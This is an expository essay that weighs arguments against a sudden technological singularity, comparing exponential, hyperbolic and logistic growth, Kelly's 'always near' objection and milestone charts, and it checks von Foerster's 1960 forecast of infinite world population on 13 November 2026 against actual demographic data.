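# The case against a sudden technological singularity, and the argument that predicted events change before they arrive

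## What the singularity thesis claims, and what "sudden" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical moment when machines that can improve their own design cause a rapid and radical break in human history. The singularity thesis is the claim that this will happen, and its best-known supporters have expected it within decades.

Many critics of the thesis deny that a machine could ever match a human mind. Others accept that one might, but dispute that the change would be sudden. They make two arguments. The first is that growth, however impressive, will produce no moment of crisis. The second is that the process, the people who hear the forecast, or the predicted event itself will have changed before the date comes.

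### History of the idea

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article for the mathematician, recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". This progress seemed to be approaching some "essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life as people knew it could not continue. The remark takes up one sentence of the 49-page article and includes no date or reference to thinking machines.

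The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the thesis in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Whether the process deserves the name "explosion" depends on how long each round of design takes, which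 Good's argument leaves open.

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030 (Vinge, 1993). He gave specific dates because a colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising it "in thirty years". He based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He saw four routes to such intelligence: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

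Vinge based his claim about speed on an analogy. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, but humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. He argued that machines running such experiments at much higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the animals. He asked what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman intelligence, and answered that the human era would already be over.

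Ray Kurzweil's charts of accelerating technology later brought the idea to a much larger public, but the most useful early criticism came before them. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson thought discussions of the singularity were too unfocused to test the idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, but Good was not one of them. Vinge replied to the comments, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change.

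### Three claims under one name

One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that people were using "the singularity" to mean at least three different things. *Verticality* is the claim that technological progress will at some point become so fast that its curve looks nearly vertical. *Superintelligence* is the claim that someone will create an intelligence greater than any human's. *Unpredictability* is the claim that people now alive can foresee almost nothing beyond a certain point. The term remained ambiguous after the symposium, and Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings from the literature and sorted the main ones into three groups much like Bostrom's.

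A person can accept any of these claims and reject the others. Machines might surpass people in every field while the world economy grows only somewhat faster than before, which would be Superintelligence without Verticality. In his reply to Bostrom, Vinge called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. He reduced his position to two points, neither of them about speed: superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for some years, and the progress that follows would be harder to understand than past advances, in kind and not only in degree.

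This exasperated Hanson, who had taken the speed to be the radical part. In a selection of posts from the open discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he gives up ("O.K. Uncle") and complains that Vinge holds dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, yet will not elaborate on them or defend them. That is a little hard on Vinge, who had offered the analogy with natural selection and, in the same discussion, ranked a very abrupt transition as the most likely outcome. But Hanson had found the weak spot, because in 1998 suddenness was the part of the thesis with the least argument behind it. It is also the part that makes the thesis alarming and that the two objections dispute.

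People often treat unpredictability as Verticality, because both make the future look like a wall. But whether an event is predictable depends on what observers know, and whether it is sudden depends on how fast it happens. Engineers can calculate the course of a detonation that lasts a fraction of a second, while nobody can say what English will sound like in a thousand years, even though it will change slowly. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who used "singular point" in an older sense, for a watershed where an imperceptible push decides which of two valleys something will descend into. The outcome is unpredictable at that point, however long the descent takes.

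The usual argument for Unpredictability also doesn't depend on speed. LessWrong's *event horizon thesis* holds that anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would have to be a superintelligence, and humans are not. Humans could still predict some things, just as a beginner at chess can foresee who will win a grandmaster's game without foreseeing the grandmaster's moves. Michael Lorrey, another contributor to the posts of Finney and colleagues, went further and described the singularity as a horizon that retreats as the observer grows more intelligent, so that nobody ever reaches it. Vinge agreed that people who became more than human would see it that way. On this view, the singularity cannot be sudden because it never arrives.

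### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

A claim of "extremely fast progress" must specify what is progressing. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad treats any version of the thesis as having three components: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this acceleration will cause a discontinuity in human history. The shape of the growth matters a great deal, and the easiest way to tell the shapes apart is to watch the doubling time.

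Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. The quantity X grows in proportion to its own size, dX/dt = rX, as money does at a fixed rate of interest. Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, because X grows more than in proportion to its size, dX/dt = gX^φ, with φ greater than 1. Logistic growth follows an S-curve, dX/dt = r(K − X)X, where K is a ceiling. It starts out almost exponential, then slows and levels off at K.

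Each quantity in the table starts at 1 and first doubles after about ten years. The hyperbolic column uses φ = 2, and the logistic column has a ceiling of 100.

| Growth | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 2 | 10 years | 10 years | 10.1 years |
| from 2 to 4 | 10 years | 5 years | 10.3 years |
| from 4 to 8 | 10 years | 2.5 years | 10.6 years |
| from 8 to 16 | 10 years | 1.25 years | 11.3 years |
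| from 16 to 32 | 10 years | 0.63 years | 13.1 years |
| from 32 to 64 | 10 years | 0.31 years | 19.2 years |
| from 64 to 128 | 10 years | 0.16 years | never |

In the hyperbolic case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on adds up to 20. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 20 years, at which point the formula reaches infinity. Mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity. The exponential quantity has only reached 4 by then. It will pass a million after about 200 years and any other number eventually, but it never becomes infinite.

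The date depends heavily on the exponent. With φ = 1.1 instead of 2, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at about year 149. Any exponent even slightly above 1 gives a finite date, which is why Sandberg finds that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in such models. Forecasts of this type also call for caution, because a small error in the exponent can shift the predicted date by decades.

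Up to a value of 16, the doubling times in the logistic column differ from the exponential ones by little more than a year, so a forecaster measuring a noisy real quantity would have trouble telling the two kinds of growth apart. Logistic growth is fastest, in units added per year, when the quantity reaches half its ceiling, here at about year 66. Some writers use "singularity" for this turning point, where growth stops accelerating.

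Supporters of the thesis have not always used these words carefully. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but he described each generation of minds creating the next on a "still-shorter time scale". The doubling time in that process shrinks, so it is closer to hyperbolic growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young advocate of building superhuman AI as soon as possible, gave a numerical example, which Hanson quotes in the posts of Finney and colleagues. In his example, computers as capable as their human designers take two years to double computer speed. Running twice as fast, they double it again in one year, then in six months, and computing power becomes infinite after four years. When Hanson criticised the example, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation.

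### What "sudden" can mean

In the most literal sense, a change is sudden when some quantity goes to infinity. Only the hyperbolic curve does this, and only in theory. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Hut (2017) compares technological singularities with those in physics and argues that when a prediction leads to division by zero, some new law or regularity will take effect first. Sandberg reports that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible.

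Vinge was not one of them. In his 1998 replies, he wrote three times that he did not mean anything would become infinite, and he called that suggestion probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity". He liked the word because it suggested a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. Vinge (2005) repeated the disclaimer in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. So a proof that no physical quantity can become infinite, though sound, does not refute him or change his "month or two".

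"Sudden" can also mean a break from the earlier trend. A quantity that has doubled every ten years for a century and then starts doubling every year has changed suddenly in this sense, even though its growth is exponential both before and after the change. The hyperbolic column of the table shows steep growth but no such break, because the same formula covers both year 1 and year 19. Someone who had fitted the right curve would not be surprised by year 19.

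A change can also be sudden because it happens faster than people's response time, the time they and their institutions need to notice it and act. Suppose a government needs five years to recognise a problem, pass a law and enforce it. In those five years, a quantity that doubles every ten years grows by 41%, one that doubles every year grows 32-fold, and one that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold. On the hyperbolic curve, a government that starts to respond at year 15 is already too late, because only five years remain, even though the quantity is still only 4.

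A change can be sudden in one of these senses but not in another. A steady exponential never reaches infinity or departs from its trend, but if its doubling time is short enough, it can still overwhelm everyone who has to deal with it. A shift from doubling every hundred years to doubling every fifty is a real break in the trend, but people would have decades to adjust. Vinge's "month or two" is frightening because hardly any legislature, court or international body can do much in that time. An objection that rules out the infinity or smooths out the break still has to address whether people would have time to respond.

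### The objections at the 1998 symposium

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford offered the shortest version of the case against a moment of crisis. He argued that the singularity disappears if the equation includes a resistive term, one that holds growth back as the quantity gets large, and he thought the real world always has such terms. Vinge replied that it would be interesting to see how the resistive term would appear, and that some apparently immovable barriers might turn out to be misconceptions. His reply is stronger than it looks, because a resistive term can remove the infinity and still allow enormous growth. The logistic curve in the table has a ceiling of 100, but a ceiling of a billion would also remove the infinity, and growth could continue for a long way before the resistance became noticeable.

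Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators, had also stopped believing in a single moment of rupture, and he came close to arguing that predicted things change before they arrive. He observed that forecasters had first been excited by population, then by energy use, then by expansion into space, then by computer memory and speed. Population growth slowed, and so did energy use. He argued that people pay most attention to whatever is just about to peak and forget that they recently felt the same about something else. On this view, the computing power that forecasters were extrapolating in 1998 was probably the next quantity to level off.

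Vinge accepted the observation about attention, but answered that computing power was a special case because it has a plausible causal connection with superhuman intelligence. He also described a scenario in which that connection is weak, because the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. He called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". He did not claim it was true, but considered it the most likely reason a singularity might not happen. Under this rule, hardware that doubled in power every two years would improve software by the same fixed amount every two years, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in what machines can do.

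## Whether growth curves contain a moment of crisis

Chislenko expected computing power to level off, as population growth and energy use had. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, raised an objection that holds even if growth never slows. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his website The Technium, he argued that an exponential curve appears to shoot up to infinity at whatever date the chart ends, so the moment of crisis moves along with the observer and nobody ever reaches it. He reposted the essay in 2026 with a preface calling a technological singularity "an ongoing illusion".

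### Where an exponential looks vertical

When a quantity has a constant doubling time, the point where its curve seems to turn steep depends on where the chart ends. If the quantity doubles every ten years, the last few decades rise almost vertically on a chart with a linear scale that stops at year 100. By year 150 the quantity is 32 times larger, so on a chart extended to that year, the old peak is at about 3% of the new height, on a stretch that looks flat.

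Philip Winston drew a series of pictures to show this, and Kelly added them to his essay. The first has a vertical "singularity" thirty years ahead. Winston then extends the curve ten years at a time, and each time the part that looked vertical becomes flat and a new vertical part appears at the edge. The last picture uses a logarithmic vertical axis, on which every doubling takes up the same height, so the curve becomes a straight line and no point on it differs from any other.

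Kelly is right about exponential growth, which has no moment of crisis. Kurzweil writes of the "knee" of the curve, where growth seems to take off, but the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis points out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that the knee moves whenever someone changes the vertical scale.

### A chart that counts back from today

Kelly's main example was "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. It plots major events in the history of life and technology on two logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

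The line on Kurzweil's chart stopped some decades before the present, and the blogger Kevin Drum extended it. In *the singularity* (2005), for Washington Monthly, he asked why the singularity was forty years away when the chart implied it was imminent. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) reports his estimate that major innovations should already have been arriving about once a week. Kurzweil answered that nobody can validly extend a line on this kind of chart.

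He was right about that, but the reason also undermines the chart. A logarithmic axis has no zero. Each step towards the present covers a tenth of the years that the previous step covered, so the line can continue forever without reaching today. Suppose that each event follows the last after half of the time remaining until now. Starting 100 years ago, the gaps are 50 years, 25 years, then 12.5 years, and after a dozen events the next is due within five days. Infinitely many events fit before the present because whoever drew the chart chose to measure time back from the present.

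The events also have to thin out into the past at the right rate. But people who compile lists of great events may thin them out without meaning to. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, suggests that both individuals and history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past. Someone who remembers one event from 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000 gets gaps of 90, 900 and 9,000 years, which make a perfectly straight line. Schmidhuber suggests this may be why there have always been plenty of prophets who think the end is near.

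Kelly claimed that Benjamin Franklin, drawing the same chart in 1800, would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. Franklin died in 1790, but that does not affect the argument. The claim can be tested with a list of milestones that Modis compiled and Kurzweil used for one version of the chart. For the invention of writing, the rise of Greek democracy, the fall of Rome and the Renaissance, the time to the next milestone was 50%, 41%, 63% and 58% of the event's age in 2000. For ages in 1800, the figures are 52%, 45%, 73% and 93%. The line is a little less regular, but it still points to the observer's own time.

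Kurzweil told Drum and Kelly that he had meant his "Countdown to Singularity" chart only to show past acceleration. Technology Liberation Front objects that a chart with that title plainly suggests the present is special. Still, his forecast does not depend on the chart. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the date of 2045 appears to come mainly from extrapolating computer hardware, together with a guess about how much computation it would take to disrupt society.

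### Kurzweil's reply

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same at every point, but denied that this mattered. He wrote that his metaphor for the singularity was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot easily see, and not a point of infinity.

He illustrated this with the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, again in three doublings, and this time the growth changed the world. The two stretches look identical on a logarithmic chart.

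A good answer to Kelly is that an exponential curve has no special point of its own but can cross a level that matters for an outside reason, such as the number of people on Earth or the computing power of a brain. The date of the crossing is the same for every observer. If lilies double their area every day, they cover the pond on one particular day, even though the curve does not change shape there.

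Kurzweil still has to show where the threshold lies. He estimates that reproducing the functions of a human brain would take between 10^14 and 10^16 operations per second. Exponential growth partly offsets errors in such estimates. If computing power doubled every year, a hundredfold error would move the date by less than seven years. A bigger risk to his argument is that crossing the threshold changes less than expected.

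The event horizon, the metaphor Kurzweil offered in place of infinity, is a weaker part of his reply because Kelly's original objection applies to it but not to the Arpanet example. Tyler, in *Against The Singularity*, observes that different things become unpredictable over different periods, and that the details of the far future have always been unpredictable. A horizon of prediction recedes as people approach it, much as Lorrey had said in 1998.

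### Whether people notice a transition from within

Kelly also claims that nobody can perceive a transition of this kind while it is under way. That claim would need separate evidence even if he were right about growth curves. He argues that to a single neuron, the growth of a mind would look like the slow addition of more neurons, and that language and writing seemed continuous to the people who acquired them. Kelly imagines a caveman telling his friends that they are all talking, and the friends asking what he means. He expects life to seem ordinary over the next hundred years, and people to recognise the change only afterwards.

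The example of language is persuasive mainly because the change probably took far longer than a lifetime, so no one could compare life before and after it. People can notice faster upheavals. Parisians in 1789 knew they were in a revolution. Physicists saw what nuclear fission might do years before 1945, and newspaper readers around the world learned of the atomic bomb within days of Hiroshima. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that people recognised most milestones instantly, including the internet and AI, and recognised some, such as nuclear energy, well beforehand.

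Kelly could answer that these events were not shifts to a new level of organisation. But if he excludes every upheaval that people notice on those grounds, no evidence could count against his claim that people miss such shifts. The claim also does little to rule out a crisis, since Kelly calls the coming shift "real" and says only that people will miss it. An unnoticed shift would be worse than an obvious one for a government that needs five years to respond.

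### Growth that is faster than exponential

Kelly's argument about curves depends on a constant doubling time, as he acknowledges when he says the singularity is always near "as long as you are in exponential growth". Under hyperbolic growth, the date is fixed and observers get closer to it. In the hyperbolic column of the earlier table, someone at year 10 can add up the remaining doubling times and get year 20, and someone at year 15 gets the same answer.

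Kurzweil calls his growth exponential, but some of his figures imply hyperbolic growth. In *Appendix L*, Bess quotes him as expecting progress to double in fourteen years and then again in seven. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into 28 years. Kelly's objection therefore works against exponential growth but not against the growth these figures describe.

In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, written for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten said he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. He wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially over time, and that even faster-than-exponential growth need not reach infinity. Suppose the first doubling takes 10 years, the second 5, the third 3.3 and the fourth 2.5, with each time equal to ten years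 divided by the number of the doubling. The doubling times shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite. A finite-time singularity requires the doubling times to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Felten's statement about the human world seemed mistaken. Economic output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but over longer periods almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially. World population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, so its doubling time fell from about 69,000 years to about 70. Christiano added that the simplest endogenous growth models, in which the economy generates the ideas that raise its output, predict this pattern.

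So the historical part of Felten's case is wrong, or at least far too strong. His conclusion about infinity still holds, and Christiano agrees that growth will probably slow well before it meets any fundamental limit. Christiano asks instead whether growth could still reach 10% or 100% a year before it slows, which most people would count as a singularity. Growth rates have risen a thousandfold in the past, but that doesn't show they will rise again. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad finds the thesis weakest on this point because he thinks its growth assumptions lack support.

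### The S-curve and its hidden ceiling

Modis thinks there is little room for further growth. He argues that all natural growth is logistic, so every exponential is the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, but expects new ones to take over. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves follows a larger S-curve, which also has a ceiling.

Early data contain almost no information about where a growth curve's ceiling is. A logistic quantity grows at its initial percentage rate multiplied by the share of the ceiling still unfilled. At 1% of the ceiling it grows at 99% of that rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it still grows at 90%. By then the matching exponential is only 11% higher. Modis himself shows that an exponential fits total US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, so a forecaster with those ninety years of figures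 could not have chosen between them. The two curves separate only at around 20% of the ceiling.

He still tries to limit how much growth can remain. He argues that something can't seriously affect society until it reaches about a tenth of its final size, and compares it before then to a seedling that a rabbit can eat. For oil, computer chips and population, he places the knee at 7% to 13% of the ceiling. A technology that already matters could then grow by a factor of 14 at most, which he considers too little to be alarming. But he had to know or assume each ceiling before he could calculate the percentage, and his ceiling for population depends heavily on the period he uses. A curve fitted to the years 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion people, while one fitted to the past two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion.

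Growth does level off, but Modis set two of his other ceilings much too low. He predicted that internet use would level off at 72% of the population in the United States, 67% in the European Union and, after ten years of growth, 33% elsewhere, though he expected a further wave later. By the mid-2020s, about nine in ten Americans and Europeans were online, as were well over half of people elsewhere. He also expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold from its 2012 level, when Intel's largest chip had about 3 billion. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor released in 2022, has 80 billion.

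### Scoring the forecast for 2025

Modis's forecast about milestones at first seems easier to score. He had combined timelines from many sources into 28 major milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Shorter gaps therefore mean more change. In 2012 he wrote that the exponential trend implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, for which his list has three.

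Modis's exponential forecast had failed before 2025 began, and by his own count that year brought no milestones either. The curve is exponential only in the milestone's number, with each gap between milestones a little less than half as long as the one before. In calendar time it is a hyperbola. It put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, had them arriving every six days by 2022, and reached infinity less than a year later. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis found that none of the five had appeared, and took this as support for his S-curve.

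The S-curve did only slightly better. It put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. Modis has since decided that the emergence of AI in 2023 was a milestone comparable to the internet. That is ten years before the S-curve's date and fourteen years after the competing curve's. He now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052.

Much of this depends on who chooses the events. For the original list, one contributor supplied events without dates, and Modis added the dates himself. Another timeline consisted of his own guesses. For the 2025 version he wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates, but 25 of the final 128 events came from ChatGPT, and he then checked and edited them. In 2012 he himself asked whether the acceleration might be "simply a matter of perception", and recalled a woman who told him that Facebook belonged on the list beside the internet. He later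 argued that milestones of the highest importance survive the passage of time, and that the fit depends mostly on the six since the Renaissance. This defence addresses the problem of forgotten events, but not the problem of recent events that seem more important now than they will in a thousand years.

### A hyperbola with a date near 2029

The historical sociologist Andrey Korotayev noticed that Kurzweil had never fitted the right formula to the milestones. His reanalysis first appeared in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). In a fuller version, Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, plots the rate of milestones per year, which is one divided by the gap to the next. Modis's series, in the form Kurzweil used, closely fits

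rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t),

where t is the calendar year. The formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation, against 28% for an exponential. It is a hyperbola, and it reaches infinity in 2029.

If the formula is right, every milestone should imply the same date, whenever the observer lived. The implied date is the milestone's year plus 2.054 times the corresponding gap.

| Milestone | Year | Years to the next | Implied date |
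|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing, first empires | about 2900 BC | 2,470 | 2166 |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | about 440 BC | 997 | 1611 |
| Decimals, fall of Rome | about 560 | 901 | 2411 |
| Renaissance | about 1460 | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1775 | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1900 | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 2042 |

Someone in 1800 who knew the formula and this list would have had only the first four dates, which are spread over eight centuries. They average about 2070, not 1800, so Kelly's claim about Franklin fails here. The last three dates fall between 2003 and 2042. The predicted date therefore depends almost entirely on a few recent events, and the close fit to billions of years of history does little to determine it.

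From 1995, the formula predicts the next milestones in 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026, while Modis counts only one, in 2023. On his list, milestones are already arriving more slowly than the hyperbola predicts. But someone who also counted smartphones and the mRNA vaccines of 2020 could make the list nearly fit.

Korotayev's best evidence against such arbitrariness is a second list, which the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled without knowing of Modis's list or using any of its sources. Panov's list has 20 events to Modis's 27, and many of them differ. The same type of formula fits it equally well, with a date of 2027. This makes it unlikely that one man's taste produced the pattern. It does not exclude Schmidhuber's explanation, because both men were looking back from the first years of this century. If memory thins out evenly into the past, both lists would follow a hyperbola with a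 date not far from when they were compiled.

Earlier calculations offer evidence both for and against Kelly's argument. Korotayev reports that in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams got 1921 from one calculation and 2025 from another. The first date is what Kelly would predict, but the second is very close to the modern figure. Panov's method, applied to his own list, gave 2004.

Korotayev reads 2029 as an inflection point after which global development slows down, not as the date of an explosion, and he thinks the slowing began decades ago. The formula shows only that the old pattern has to end by 2029, so it cannot establish a slowdown. His argument for one rests largely on a precedent. World population followed a formula of the same type, with almost the same date, and stopped following it in the early 1970s. A 2025 article by Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev, which HSE University lists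 beside his chapter *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, uses nearly the same dates quite differently. The three rate the probability of human-level AI by 2027 to 2029 as close to one, and expect a fundamental change in how humanity evolves.

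## The population singularity predicted for 13 November 2026

Korotayev's precedent, the forecast of world population, is the best-tested prediction of a finite-time singularity, because it gave an exact date, that date has passed, and governments count people far more reliably than anyone counts milestones. The Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot, all in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, published the forecast in *Science* in 1960, in an article called *Doomsday*. They calculated that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

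### From cooperation to infinity

The derivation starts from the standard equation for a population of size N, dN/dt = aN, where a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. If a falls linearly as N rises, the population follows a logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

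Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different because they can communicate. Animals that cannot communicate mostly compete with one another. People can form coalitions, and a population with strong enough links behaves like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition may protect its members better and raise their standard of living, so a would rise with N. The authors assumed that it rises as a power of N:

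a = a₀N^(1/k)

Putting this into the first equation gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

The exponent is greater than 1 for any positive k, so growth is hyperbolic. Integrating the equation gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

where K is a constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. The authors called t₀ "doomsday".

Cooperation plausibly makes people richer and safer, and for most of history that meant more surviving children. The weak step is the assumption that births will keep exceeding deaths by an ever wider margin as people's lives improve. The equation makes this assumption because the quantity a combines births and deaths in one number.

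### The fit to two thousand years

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards, after dropping any that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

with a margin of 5.5 years either way on the date. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. With k so close to 1, the exponent in the growth equation is 2.01, almost the same as in the hyperbolic column of the first table.

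The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke and points to the error margin, which runs from May 2021 to May 2032.

The formula's results become absurd only close to the predicted date. One year before, it gives a population of 179 billion, enough to make all of Earth's land about as crowded as Bangladesh is now. It reaches one person per square metre of land about eleven hours before the predicted moment. The authors expected technology to keep feeding everyone, and wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death".

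They also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using the population figures available at the time. If so, Kelly's objection would not apply to the population curve.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives a strong reason to doubt this. Yakovenko fitted population estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that the hyperbola holds only from about 1700. Before then, population followed a slower curve that reaches infinity in the year 3130, so a forecast made in Elizabeth I's time would have given a date eleven centuries after 2026. Around 1700 the number of people added each year quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If the older pattern had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today.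 A change in the pattern can therefore make growth much faster than the old formula implied, as well as slower.

The formula also fits ancient populations poorly. For AD 1 it gives 95 million people, while modern estimates start at about 170 million. It gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The original paper points this out.

### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

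The table compares the formula with estimates from the United Nations' 2024 revision, in billions of people. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) uses the same revision.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Formula as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 93% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 88% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 94% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 112% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 155% |
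| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 337% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 1,170% |

For more than thirty years, the supposedly hysterical forecast underestimated the world's population. *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987) dates that milestone to 11 July 1987 and the fourth billion to thirteen years earlier. The formula had predicted five billion in 1989 and four billion in 1980. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists the follow-ups in *Science*, which include James Serrin's "Is 'Doomsday' on Target?" from 1975 and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987, whose title matches these figures. Population later fell behind the formula, which predicted eight billion in 2003, nineteen years before the world reached that number in November 2022.

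Writers disagree about when the formula failed. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) dates the departure from 1960, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) from the late 1970s, and the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs interviewed, from about 1993. Yakovenko, who fitted his own curve, places it after 2000. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The annual growth rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports, when the formula gave only 1.6%. The actual rate then fell while the formula's kept rising, and the two crossed in the mid-1970s. By then the world's population was above the formula's figure, and it stayed above for another twenty years.

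In 1987, someone who watched only the total population would have thought the formula's predictions were too low, but the growth rate had been falling for 24 years and was a better sign that the formula would fail.

*Binary Population Growth Processes* (Fowler, 1983) still defended an equation in which growth depends on the square of population. One calculation of this kind gave 5.7 billion people for 1990 and 8.0 billion for 2000. The UN correctly forecast 5.3 billion and 6.2 billion.

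The world's population has not sustained even a constant growth rate. In *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1977) calculated that the rate of the time, if it continued, would produce about 15 billion people by 2050. The UN now projects 9.66 billion for that year and a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

The day passed, and the news treated it as a curiosity. Selecciones (2026) had reported a world population of 8.3 billion in February, and by November it was somewhat higher. Gibbs observes that many countries now worry about low birth rates and shrinking workforces. The error margin leaves the forecast open until 2032, but even with that later date, the otherwise unchanged formula gives almost 15 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the real number.

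### Why growth slowed

Demographers call the underlying process the demographic transition. Better food, sanitation and medicine lower death rates first, while families stay large, so population grows quickly. Birth rates fall later, and growth slows. The steepest part of the 1960 curve came from the middle of this process, when death rates had fallen in most of the world but birth rates had not. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two today.

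Von Foerster and colleagues had wanted something like this. They ended their article by proposing a "population servo", or "peoplo-stat", which would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. They thought finding a way to keep the population constant mattered more than the level chosen. In 1960 this meant halving the birth rate and bringing the average family down to just above two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned proposals for legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. Time reported the tax idea in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*

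Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the formula but a little unfair to the article, which ends with a call for exactly this. The world's birth rate is now less than half its 1960 level, and the average family is close to the size von Foerster and his co-authors wanted, although most countries never set up the population control mechanism they proposed.

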